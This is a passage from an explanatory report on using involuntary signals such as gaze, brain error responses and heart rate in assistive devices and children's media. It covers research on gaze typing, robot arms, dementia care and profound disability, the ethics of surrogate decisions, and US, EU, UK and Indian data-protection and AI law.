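A threshold does not prevent every mistake. In a test on mobile phones, *GazeBlend* (2025) found that 41% of selections on the home screen were false when people used dwell time both to move between screens and to select items. The rate was 5% inside a music player. When people moved between screens with gestures instead, the home-screen rate fell to 21%.

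Better keyboards can recover some of the lost speed. *There Is More to Dwell Than Meets the Eye* reports 18.3 words per minute with several short thresholds, against 12.9 with a single fixed one. But results from non-disabled volunteers may be too optimistic. In *Improving Dwell-Based Gaze Typing with Dynamic, Cascading Dwell Times*, 17 non-disabled people averaged 12.39 words per minute with a threshold that changed as they typed, while five people with ALS averaged 9.51.

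Language models can reduce the number of letters a person has to type. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, tested a system that expands the initials of a sentence into up to five complete sentences. With it, one man with ALS went from 4.05 to 6.54 words per minute in scripted conversations, and another went from 8.1 to 10.4 in unscripted ones. The device speaks a sentence only after the user selects it. The model was worse at guessing the first man's own words than scripted ones, and a tired user might accept a sentence that is close to what they meant. But that user could notice the difference and correct it later.

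### Brain responses that the person can confirm

A person who cannot press a button might still correct a robot arm through the brain's involuntary response to errors, which developers can turn into a reward. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (2021), Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues used this response to teach an arm how widely each person wanted it to steer around obstacles such as a wine glass. Participants held a joystick and released it when they expected a collision, and a decoder learned to recognise the brain activity that accompanied a release.

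The software then gave each path the arm had taken a weight of 1 − P, where P was the decoder's estimate of the probability of an error response. Paths that had probably not alarmed the person therefore counted for more in the software's estimate of that person's preferences. The decoder was right only about 70% of the time when it ran continuously during the arm's movements, but the arm could adapt after fewer than five demonstrations. The robot's own software still handled obstacle avoidance, which limited the effect of a misread brain signal.

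All 13 participants were able-bodied. A completely paralysed person could not release a joystick, so the developers would need another way to calibrate the decoder. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues also used error responses as a reward, and detected them with 91% balanced accuracy in seven people. Their robot was learning what human gestures meant, so this task also required people to move.

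Studies with disabled people have mostly tested only whether researchers can detect the response. *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities* (Usama, Niazi and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from ten people with cerebral palsy, eight with an amputation and 25 who had had a stroke. The participants attempted wrist and ankle movements while a sham brain-computer interface gave them feedback, and the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards. *Error-Related Neural Responses Recorded by Electroencephalography During Post-stroke Rehabilitation Movements* (Kumar, Fang and colleagues, 2019) reports that brain activity in 15 stroke patients differed depending on whether they completed an exercise in time. Neither experiment trained a device. Everyday use also remains largely untested, since all 13 studies in the review *Error-related potentials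 detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* took place in laboratories.

If such a device reaches people with paralysis, most of them will be able to say, using eye movements if necessary, whether the arm now moves as they want. The brain response is involuntary, but the person can confirm or deny the intention it stands for. The objection to rewarding involuntary signals is therefore much weaker here than for the toddler's tablet.

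### Inferring preferences in profound intellectual disability

People with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities typically express themselves through facial expressions, sounds and movements rather than words, signs or pictures, and how they do so differs from person to person. Carers watch whether someone reaches for something or turns away, and whether they smile or stiffen. Carers can also offer the same choice repeatedly.

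Suppose a carer offers a woman a shaker and a soft ball ten times, and she takes the shaker eight times. If she were choosing at random, she would take it at least eight times in about 5% of such tests, so the result is fair evidence of a preference. The carer also has to swap the positions of the objects, because a woman who always reaches to her right would otherwise seem to prefer whatever was there. Repeating the test on another day would show whether the preference lasts. Even a reliable result only ranks the two objects, and she might have preferred something she wasn't offered, such as going outside.

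A person who cannot reach for things may only be able to look at them. In *Eye-tracking-based experimental paradigm to assess social-emotional abilities in young individuals* (2022), Cavadini, Courbois and Gentaz adapted looking tasks from infant research for nine young people with profound disabilities. However, a longer look is as hard to interpret in this group as it is in infants.

Bodily signals are not necessarily more objective than behaviour. Defrin, Benromano and Pick (2021) concluded in *Specific Behavioral Responses Rather Than Autonomic Responses* that particular behaviours can indicate acute pain in people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, and that autonomic responses, including changes in heart rate, are a poorer guide. Carers who know the person are often the best source, but their reports cannot be checked against the person's own.

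### INSENSION

The EU-funded project INSENSION tried to automate some of this interpretation. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published in the European Commission's research database, CORDIS, describes the planned system as a prosthesis for communication. For example, it might detect that a person was cold and switch on the heating. It could also help new carers, who may need three months to learn the signals of a child with complex needs, according to CORDIS's *Increasing independence and a voice for the profoundly disabled*.

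The project began with questionnaires for carers, which *Communication assessment in people with PIMD* (Engelhardt, Krämer and colleagues) tested with the relatives and support workers of 21 people. The researchers then built software that combined facial expressions, gestures, sounds and bodily signals with information about the room. *Recognition of Behaviour Patterns for People with Profound Intellectual and Multiple Disabilities* (Dovgan, Valič and colleagues, 2021) tested this software on recordings of two people at a kindergarten, so the results do not come from adults. The software had to classify each ten-second stretch by the person's inner state and by whether they were trying to communicate.

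| Person | What the software classified | Categories in the recordings | Best balanced accuracy | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inner state | Neutral, pleasure, displeasure | 62% | 33% |
| 1 | Attempt to communicate | None, comment, demand | 76% | 33% |
| 2 | Inner state | Neutral, pleasure | 69% | 50% |
| 2 | Attempt to communicate | None, comment, demand, protest | 62% | 25% |

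Balanced accuracy is the share of examples the software recognised in each category, averaged across the categories, so software that always answered "neutral" would score poorly. All four results beat guessing, but they are probably somewhat too high because they are the best scores from the 1,280 combinations of methods and settings that Dovgan and colleagues tried.

The recordings contained no examples of displeasure from the second person and only five of protest from either. Carers try to prevent distress, and provoking it to collect data would be unethical. The software therefore had the least training data on the signals that matter most for deciding when to stop. A system trained without examples of one person's displeasure might classify it as neutral and continue.

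The labels also limit what the software can learn. Even carers sometimes struggled to label the behaviour. If everyone around a person mistakes a grimace for a smile, the software will repeat the mistake. But carers could correct its decisions, and its developers rewarded it for matching the labels, not for producing more smiles. It could alert a carer that someone seemed unhappy or switch a media player on or off.

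### Music and robots in dementia care

The British project RadioMe built a radio for people with dementia who live at home. A watch measures the person's heart rate. When the software detects stress, it fades out the radio and plays music from the person's own playlist until the heart rate suggests they have calmed down. The software uses heart rate as information about the person's state and does not try to make them listen for longer.

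*RadioMe* (Street, Fernie and colleagues, 2025) reports on an early version that ten people tried at home. The researchers had trained the software to detect stress using data from 15 healthy people over 60. They wanted to retrain it on participants' own episodes of agitation, but the three people who tried to record these forgot to fill in the log or press the button. The participants also thought "agitation" was the wrong word. One described a feeling of shrinking, and a carer said that her spouse became quiet and distant. Without the retraining, the music started at random moments.

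All the participants had the capacity to consent, so they could tell the researchers that the timing was wrong and the songs had become repetitive. A person with advanced dementia might have been unable to report either problem.

The researchers' visits to compile the playlists also showed that reactions can be misleading. One man sat almost motionless through songs he identified as favourites, while a woman danced to some of hers and sometimes cried. A system that rewarded smiles and movement would have dropped the man's favourite songs. Relatives could be misleading too, since some suggested music they liked more than the person with dementia did.

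*Real-time detection of agitation in people with dementia* (Farina, Brewster and colleagues, 2025) tested RadioMe in the homes of 20 people with agitation for up to four months, adding the calming playlists for the second half. Participants generally found the system acceptable, although the watches often failed to connect. The researchers found no evidence that it worsened agitation or quality of life, but this does not show that it helped.

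Companion robots come closer to using attention as a reward. PARO, a furry robotic seal with touch sensors, learns to repeat whatever it was doing when someone stroked it, according to its manufacturer. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Wendy Moyle and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 415 residents of 28 Australian care facilities. One group received a working PARO, another received the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and a third received usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one, but it was no better than the switched-off one at improving mood or reducing agitation. The trial did not test the robot's learning separately.

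Other programmes rely on the person's history. According to *Measuring the effects of a personalized music intervention on agitated behaviors*, staff in one widely used programme play nursing-home residents the music they liked as young adults. A system that adapts to residents' present reactions might choose quite different music, and carers would then have to decide which to play.

### Earlier values and present experience

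Suppose a man despised quiz shows all his life and often said so to his daughter. He now has advanced dementia, and a tablet in his care home has learned that he looks longest at quiz shows. He also smiles at some of them.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a person's earlier values should govern decisions after dementia has destroyed their autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, he distinguished two kinds of interest. Experiential interests, such as enjoying a song, concern how life feels. Critical interests concern whether what a person values becomes reality. For example, a sailor may want a wooden boat he loved to survive, and someone can satisfy that wish even after he has died. Dworkin thought critical interests also survive dementia, even if the person no longer understands them.

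Dworkin applied this to Margo, a woman with dementia who seems happy. He imagined that she had earlier signed an instruction to refuse life-saving treatment if she developed the disease. As *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* explains, he argued for following the instruction because critical interests take priority. The man's dislike of quiz shows may matter much less. If they merely bored him, that interest has probably gone. But if he thought spending an afternoon watching one was an undignified way to live, Dworkin's argument gives his daughter a reason to turn the show off, however long he looks at it.

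The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that a decision made now can affect only the person's present and future. She held that interests the man can no longer care about should not outweigh those he has today. She also argued that dementia may change someone's psychology so much that the earlier person no longer exists, in which case that person's wishes would have no authority over the man in the chair. Dworkin could use the example of the sailor's boat to answer her first point, but her second challenges his assumption that both sets of interests belong to one person.

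Attention signals matter most under Dresser's view, because they may be evidence of what the man is experiencing. But that view requires evidence that he is enjoying the show, and a long look alone is not enough.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She distinguishes valuing something from being able to act on that value. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's disease may still care about her family but be too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks the woman's remaining values should count, and that a surrogate should help her act on them. If the man in the care home still cares about seeing his daughter, filling her visits with quiz shows could work against him, even if he looks at the screen more than at her.

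The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets a lower threshold, arguing that controlling one's own experience by making choices deserves protection even when the choices do not express deeper values. On her view, if the man pushes the tablet away, his carers have a reason to remove it even before they know whether he has a considered objection.

None of these arguments applies to an adult who has never been able to form such values. Many people with lifelong intellectual disabilities do care about particular people and activities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that surrogates should try to reconstruct their point of view. It adds that a surrogate should not treat any single attachment as decisive, because one thing a person values may badly damage other things they value. It recommends falling back on general goods, such as comfort and freedom from pain, only for people who lack even these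 attachments.

### Best interests and will and preferences

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 assesses capacity separately for each decision. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. Any means of communication counts, so a paralysed woman who answers questions with her eyes can have full capacity.

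Under the Act, anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests. They must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the decision, and must consult family and carers where practicable. A valid advance refusal of treatment is binding, but otherwise the Act does not rank past wishes above present ones. The man's daughter would have to consider both his old contempt for quiz shows and his smiles.

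The Act is stricter about research. If a participant without capacity appears to object to something, including by showing signs of resistance, researchers must generally stop doing it unless they are protecting the person from harm or discomfort. They must also withdraw anyone who shows in any way that they want to leave. Under these rules, a gesture can count as a signal to stop even if the person does not understand the study.

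Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires support for people in exercising their legal capacity and respect for their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that, where significant efforts fail to determine an adult's will and preferences, the "best interpretation" of them must replace a judgement of best interests. The surrogate then asks what the person wants, or would want, instead of what would be good for them. The committee's reading of Article 12 is contested, partly because it gives little guidance when the evidence is conflicting or scarce.

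For a woman with a profound disability from birth, most of that evidence consists of her reactions. The committee's standard therefore gives carers a stronger reason to study her expressions and looks than a standard based on general goods would, but it also requires them to interpret those reactions. A care home that chose videos for her only by how long she looked at them would skip both that interpretation and the questions that the English Act requires.

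### Whether refusing involuntary signals would silence people

A rule against using any involuntary signal would do serious harm. If nobody could act on a grimace, a woman who cannot speak, sign or point would have no say in whether her carers turned the music off. Software that detects the grimace when the usual carer is away could give her more influence over her day.

That is a good argument for using her signals as information, but a much weaker one for using them as reward. INSENSION's software could learn what her expressions meant without being rewarded when she produced more of them. A ban that covered only rewards would still allow this use. It would also allow eye-controlled speech, because users direct their gaze deliberately.

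A music player that learns what comforts her is a harder case. It could try several pieces and more often play the ones after which she grimaced less. A good carer does something similar, but a complete ban on rewarding involuntary signals would prevent the player from learning this way. She might then be left with music a relative guessed she would like, with no way to improve on the guess.

But a music player trained to reduce her grimaces would be rewarded just as much if the music left her too exhausted to grimace, or if she had turned away from the camera. Her carers would need to check how she slept, ate and responded to people, and watch for signs of distress that the software had not learned to detect. If the player used only a small set of pieces chosen by people who know her, the risk would be modest and she could benefit.

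A music player rewarded for how long she looked towards the speaker would be much harder to defend, because she might look for a long time without enjoying the music. Her reactions would have more influence over what was played, but she would have no more control over how they were interpreted.

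## Data-protection rules for children's attention data

Data-protection law governs how organisations collect, use, share and delete information about people. It regulates how the tablet's maker handles recordings of a child's gaze more closely than what the software is designed to achieve with them. American, European and British law all let a parent permit the recording, under different conditions. India's ban on monitoring children's behaviour, which has exceptions, takes effect in May 2027.

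### United States: COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) protects children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces it through a detailed rule. The FTC published the latest version, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), in April 2025. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

COPPA applies to commercial online services directed to children, and to other services whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's data. The tablet is plainly directed to children. A general video app on a parent's phone usually isn't, so the company can train the app's recommender on a toddler's viewing without COPPA applying, unless it knows a child is watching.

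Any video containing a child's image counts as personal information. Before the tablet sends footage to the maker's servers, the maker must tell a parent what it will collect and how it intends to use it. It must also get consent first, in a way that reasonably ensures the person consenting is the parent. Checking a payment card or an identity document can be enough. A material change in use requires new consent. If parents had agreed only to let the camera dim the screen when a child looked tired, the maker would have to ask again before training on the footage.

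If the maker wants to pass the footage to another company that builds AI models, it needs separate consent from the parent, because the FTC does not regard disclosure for AI training as integral to a service. The maker can request this consent during the same sign-up process, but the parent must give it by a distinct action. If the parent refuses, the maker cannot deny the child access to the service.

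This second consent covers only disclosures to third parties. If the maker trains its own model, the ordinary consent to collection and use is enough, if the notice describes that use. A contractor that only supports the service's internal operations is not a third party, but it becomes one if it uses the footage for its own purposes. The rule lists personalising content as an internal operation but does not list training models, so it is less certain whether a contractor hired to train the maker's model counts as a third party.

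The maker also cannot make a child's participation depend on giving more personal information than the activity reasonably needs. A tablet can play clips without recording where a child looks, so the maker would struggle to justify requiring that recording when a parent objects to training on gaze.

The maker may keep the footage only for as long as is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has named, and never indefinitely. It must publish a policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it. The FTC had proposed to bar companies from keeping data for a "secondary purpose". Mental Health America supported the proposal and expected it to stop platforms from using children's data to optimise harmful design features. The FTC removed the phrase because it had caused confusion, and explained that a company may have several purposes, including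 improving a service and personalising its content. A maker that lists "improving our clip selection" as a purpose can therefore keep gaze data for training for a limited time.

Recent enforcement has concerned more familiar breaches:

- Mondaq's *FTC COPPA enforcement still alive and well* describes a proposed settlement with Apitor, which makes robot toys. The FTC accused it of letting another company's software collect children's locations without parental consent. Apitor would have to delete unlawfully collected data unless it remedied the breach, and a $500,000 penalty was suspended because of its finances.
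- A court approved a $10 million settlement with Disney, according to the National Law Review's *Court Approves Disney’s $10 Million FTC Settlement Resolving COPPA Enforcement Action* (2026). The complaint included failing to label some YouTube videos as made for children, a label that switches off certain data collection.
- TikTok agreed in August 2026 to pay $400 million over claims that it had illegally collected data from children under 13, as Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit* reported. In September, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026), a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree between TikTok and the FTC.

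None of these cases concerned gaze or what a company had trained its software to maximise. Members of Congress have introduced several more bills on children's privacy, but Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) reported in June that they had stalled again.

### European Union and United Kingdom: the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers people of every age, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. For the tablet, the realistic choices are consent and "legitimate interests", which requires the company to weigh its own interests against the person's, with particular care if the person is a child. A maker relying on legitimate interests would have to argue that its interest in longer viewing outweighs a toddler's interest in not having their gaze recorded at home. Consent is safer,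 and separate rules on reading information from a user's device often require it.

Under Article 8, when an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it if the child is below a set age. The age is 16, but member states can lower it to as little as 13. The UK uses 13. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* gives ministers a new power to make regulations under Article 8. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the power concerns this age of digital consent. An 18-month-old would need a parent's consent whatever age ministers chose.

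Under purpose limitation, the maker must collect data for specified and explicit purposes and must not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. European regulators have advised that a phrase such as "improving the user's experience" is usually too vague. If a parent agreed to gaze tracking so that stories would pause when the child looked away, the maker would need new consent to train a model that prevents the child from looking away.

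Keeping a record of which voices hold a child's gaze is profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as interests or behaviour. The GDPR calls for special protection when companies profile children, but it doesn't ban the practice. Its strictest limits on automated decisions apply to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit. Choosing the next nursery rhyme probably wouldn't have such an effect, though thousands of these choices together could matter a great deal. Because the tablet monitors young children in a new way, its maker would almost certainly have to assess the risks in writing before starting.

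### The UK Children's Code

The UK also has a statutory code, the Children's Code, for online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including connected toys. The regulator and the courts must take the code into account when they apply data-protection law. Three of its standards are relevant to the tablet.

Under the standard on detrimental use, companies should not use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing, or in ways that go against government advice or other rules. Nobody has yet tested a tablet like this one, so a regulator would find it hard to show that training on gaze causes harm. But the accompanying guidance on features that keep children engaged advises against using personal data to extend a session automatically, and gives data-driven autoplay as an example. A tablet that picks each new clip based on the child's gaze and starts it unprompted closely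 fits that description.

The profiling standard requires companies to switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason to leave it on. They may profile children only if they take measures to protect those children from harmful effects, especially harmful content. A version of the tablet that plays clips in a fixed order would undermine any argument by the maker that the tablet cannot work without profiling.

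The standard on nudging mainly forbids designs that lead children to give up unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings. A jingle that draws a child's eyes back to the screen does neither directly, so the standard is less relevant here than it sounds.

British law has since moved closer to the code. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, online services that children are likely to use must consider how best to protect and support them when designing data processing. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, calls this a legally binding, child-specific design duty that the EU's GDPR does not contain. Most of the Act's data-protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Parker's *Key data protection changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The duty gives a regulator grounds to ask what the tablet's software rewards, but it does not prescribe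 what the software should reward.

### India's ban on behavioural monitoring

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child. The Act's section on children comes into force on 13 May 2027, according to *Section 9* on DPDP Wiki, a site that reproduces the official text. A company will then need verifiable consent from a parent before it processes a child's data, and will have to avoid processing that is likely to harm the child's wellbeing.

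The Act goes further than the other laws by prohibiting tracking and behavioural monitoring of children, as well as advertising targeted at them. A parent's consent does not lift the prohibition. The Act does not define behavioural monitoring, but the term's ordinary meaning very likely covers a camera that records which clips hold a toddler's gaze. The maker would have to remove the feature or find an exemption.

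DPDP Wiki's *Fourth Schedule* reproduces the exemptions, which lift both the ban and the requirement for parental consent. Health professionals may process a child's data to the extent needed to protect the child's health. Schools may monitor behaviour for their educational activities or for safety, while nurseries and day-care centres may do so only for safety. Any company may process data to the extent needed to keep harmful material away from a child. None of the exemptions covers home entertainment.

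A school could perhaps use a gaze-tracking reading program under its own exemption. If the program's maker then used the recordings to improve a product it sold to families, that use would fall outside the school's educational activities. In *Children's Data*, Devprakash (2025) asks whether India's exemptions are too broad and depart too far from good practice elsewhere.

The ban may also be too broad in one respect, because it does not distinguish between using gaze as reward and using it as information. A camera used to detect distress so that the tablet could go quiet would also be monitoring behaviour. The maker could rely on the exemption for harmful material if a particular clip had upset the child, but probably not if the child were only tired.

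Adults with disabilities get only part of this protection. The Act requires a guardian's consent for a person with a disability who has a lawful guardian, but the ban on monitoring covers only children. A later government order clarified the consent requirements for both groups, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). Enforcement is also in doubt. *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) reports that the body meant to decide cases has been established in law but does not exist in practice.

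### Gaze and the definition of biometric data

COPPA and the GDPR don't treat every measurement of a face or body as biometric data. COPPA covers biometric identifiers that can be used for automated or semi-automated recognition of an individual, such as fingerprints or facial templates. The GDPR defines biometric data similarly, and gives it the stronger protection of a "special category" only when an organisation processes it to identify someone uniquely. Software can measure whether a child is looking at the screen without identifying the child.

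The FTC came close to covering such measurements when it proposed to include "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data", which would have covered gaze estimated from a camera image. Companies objected that this would hamper virtual reality, connected toys and speech-controlled apps. The FTC dropped the phrase because it might include data that cannot currently be used to identify and contact anyone. One respondent had also asked the FTC to list brain-wave and heart-rate patterns, but the final list includes neither.

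The FTC rejected a request to cover only identifiers that a company uses for recognition. A detailed recording of eye movements could therefore count under COPPA if it were distinctive enough to recognise a child, even if nobody used it that way. Rough gaze estimates from a tablet camera at home are unlikely to be that distinctive. Under the GDPR, the company's purpose would matter more.

| What the maker holds | COPPA biometric identifier? | GDPR special-category biometric data? | Protection that remains |
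|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the child's face | Not the video itself | Not unless used to identify | Personal data under both laws |
| Facial template for telling siblings apart | Yes | Yes | Full protection under both |
| Detailed eye-movement recording | If it can recognise the child | If used to identify | Personal data if linked to the child |
| Seconds of looking per clip, with the tablet's serial number | No | No | Personal data under both laws |
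| Totals for thousands of children, with no identifiers | No | No | Usually none |

So gaze recorded only to measure attention will usually fall outside the definitions of biometric data in COPPA and the GDPR, but still be covered by both laws. COPPA treats a device's serial number as personal information if it can be used to recognise a user over time and across services. It also covers any other information about a child that a company collects from the child online and combines with such an identifier. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The main effect of falling outside the biometric definitions is that the data loses the GDPR's stronger protection, which usually requires explicit consent.

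Under COPPA, a company does not need parental consent to collect a persistent identifier, such as a serial number, if it collects no other personal information and uses the identifier only for internal operations, which include personalising content. The tablet's maker might claim this exemption if the tablet analysed the video itself and sent the maker only a serial number and the seconds of looking. The claim should fail on the rule's wording, because looking times combined with a serial number are themselves personal information. But the FTC declined to limit personalisation to choices that the user makes, and no decision has addressed whether the exemption covers gaze data.

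The FTC also considered stopping companies from using this exemption to contact a child in ways that "encourage or prompt use" of a service. Critics said the wording would cover messages such as homework reminders, and the FTC agreed that it was too broad. It added that it could still act against unfair or deceptive practices that prolong use and increase the risk of harm to children.

Gaze data can also gain special protection in Europe as health data, which is a special category. Perochon and colleagues used gaze and facial movement to help identify autistic toddlers, and a maker that inferred autism from a child's gaze would be processing health data. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories to include data that reveals sensitive information indirectly, but it is less clear whether merely holding recordings that could support such an inference counts as processing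 health data.

Proposed EU reforms could also narrow protection. Stevens & Bolton report that the reforms would change the rules on when pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name, counts as personal data. A research company that received children's gaze records under random codes, and could not link them to the children, might then have fewer duties. The UK has not adopted this change.

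### What parental consent leaves open

Two companies could use the same consent form but train their software for different goals. Both tell parents that the camera measures where the child looks, that the company uses this to personalise clips and improve its software, and that it deletes the recordings after six months. One company trains its software to choose stories that children can follow, and checks the results with comprehension tests. The other trains its software to maximise how long children look. A parent who signed both forms could not tell from them how the products differ.

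COPPA requires the notice to explain how the company intends to use the data, but not to name the reward the software is trained to maximise. The GDPR is stricter because it requires an explicit purpose, and a European regulator might well require a company that cites "personalisation" to disclose that it aims for longer viewing. Even then, the parent would learn what the software maximises but could do nothing about it except refuse consent. A valid consent form doesn't settle the ethical question of whether a parent's agreement can justify such a reward.

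Software can follow good privacy practice and still learn, just as effectively, which voice stops a child from turning away. Its maker could process the video entirely on the tablet, delete each frame within a second and send nothing to its servers. In the FTC's consultation, some companies argued that COPPA does not apply to a photograph that stays on the device, since nobody has collected it online. If they are right, the maker might not need consent under COPPA.

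Of the data-protection rules, the Children's Code and India's ban come closest to regulating the reward a system is trained on. The Code discourages data-driven autoplay, and the ban removes the attention signal. Rules on manipulation and engagement-based feeds, such as those under the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act, address a system's aim more directly.

### Deletion and trained models

Under COPPA, a parent can tell the maker to stop using a child's data and to delete it. The GDPR gives a similar right when someone withdraws consent, and specifically covers data that online services collected from children. Deleting a recording is simple, but it does not change a model already trained on it.

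The tablet might contain a profile of the individual child, with scores for each clip and voice. The maker can erase this profile, and the tablet will start again as if with a new child. The tablet might also contain a general model, trained on data from, say, 10,000 children, that predicts how long a toddler will look at a clip. Each child's data slightly altered millions of numbers in the model, and nobody can separate one child's effect from the rest. The reliable way to remove that effect is to retrain the model without the child's data, which may cost a lot and leave the model almost unchanged.

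COPPA defines deletion in terms of personal information in retrievable form. A model that only predicts average looking times may contain no such information, so one parent's deletion request would probably not apply to it. European data-protection authorities judge models case by case. They advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it. They also advised that a regulator could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully.

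American regulators have also required companies to destroy models. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent. The settlement gave companies a reason to obtain consent before training, since they could lose the model as well as the data. But this remedy depends on the data having been collected unlawfully. If a parent validly consented to the training and later withdrew that consent, the company would have no clear duty under COPPA to delete the general model.

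Even a perfect right to deletion would protect only the children whose data the maker had collected. After the maker deleted every recording on time, a model trained on those recordings could still choose clips for a tablet with no camera. A child using that tablet might find it just as hard to look away, but the maker would have no gaze data about that child for the parents to inspect or delete.

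## Rules on manipulation, emotion recognition and engagement-based feeds

Some newer laws limit what a company may build with an attention signal, even when a parent has validly agreed to its collection. The EU names viewing time as a signal that needs special justification when the viewer is a child. New York and California restrict personalised feeds for minors, and California has also banned some AI toys.

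### EU guidelines on recommendations for children

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms that minors can use to provide them with a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) explain what the Commission expects under this article. Paragraph 65, on recommender systems, treats two kinds of data differently.

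"Implicit engagement-based signals" are data from which a platform infers what users prefer, such as viewing time and click-through rates. A platform should rely on them only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests, and only for a clearly defined use with safeguards. Platforms should give priority to "explicit user-provided signals", which are deliberate feedback such as choosing topics, answering a survey or tapping "show me less". Kuaishou's published reward relies mainly on playing time, so a platform that used it for European children would have to justify that choice.

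Other paragraphs limit the design around the feed. Platforms should not expose minors to features that are aimed mainly at engagement and may lead to overuse, including endless scrolling and autoplay videos. Recommendations should not depend on behavioural data that captures most of what a minor does on the platform. Minors should be able to reset their feed permanently, and platforms should assess the risks of an AI chatbot before offering it to them.

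Paragraph 65 does not specify what evidence a best-interests assessment needs. A company could test whether children learn or sleep better, or simply argue that children like a personalised feed. The paragraph also applies the same test whether a system uses viewing time as a reward or as information. A platform that dropped a clip because toddlers kept turning it off would also be relying on an implicit signal, but that use is much easier to defend.

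The preference for explicit signals assumes that the child can give them. An 18-month-old cannot choose topics or answer a survey, and a parent's answers would reflect the parent's preferences. If a platform could not justify using a toddler's viewing time, it would need another way to order the clips, such as having people who know what suits toddlers choose the sequence. Under the guidelines, platforms should already consider offering minors recommendations not based on profiling.

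The Commission will use these non-binding guidelines as a benchmark when it decides whether a platform complies with Article 28. Following them does not guarantee compliance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively. The Commission has also started to act against engagement-driven design under other parts of the DSA. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act.

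The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and makes it available to the public. A video-sharing app fits this definition, but the tablet does not, because it plays clips that the maker supplies. An offline app, a robot tutor and a typical talking toy also fall outside the definition. Article 19 exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets from the duty in Article 28, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. Toddlers who watch on a parent's account may get little protection even on a large platform, because Article 28 does not require the platform to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor.

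### Manipulation and exploitation under the AI Act

The EU AI Act covers AI systems in general, including those in tablets, toys and robots. It bans manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities related to age or disability, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published guidelines on them that month, which an official said were not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, originally due to apply in August 2026, while leaving the bans in force.

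The ban on manipulation applies only if a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision. This test is poorly suited to toddlers, because an 18-month-old doesn't make informed decisions about clips.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability has no such condition. It applies to a system that exploits a person's age or disability, materially distorts their behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's aim or its effect, so a maker that meant no harm could still break the law.

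A regulator could plausibly argue that the tablet exploits a toddler's age, because toddlers have less control over their attention than adults, and that training on gaze distorts behaviour by prolonging looking. Significant harm would be harder to show. No study has tested such a tablet, and Essex and colleagues found only a small effect after seven minutes of fantastical cartoons. Under the Act, harm can accumulate over time, so a regulator could consider months of lost sleep or conversation, but it would still need evidence of the loss.

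The Commission's guidelines on the bans give examples involving children. One is an AI toy that keeps a child interested by encouraging increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Another is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play. Both systems adapt to hold a child's interest, but they also pose an obvious danger. A tablet that only repeats its most-watched clips is a weaker case for a ban unless someone can show that it leads to a similar danger.

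This ban also protects adults, unlike the DSA's duty towards minors. Suppose the care-home tablet, having learned that a man with dementia looks longest at quiz shows, began playing them through the night. If he lost enough sleep to become ill, the ban could apply, even though the software had only learned what held his gaze. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the bans may still be unlawful under other laws, such as the GDPR.

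### Emotion recognition and eye tracking

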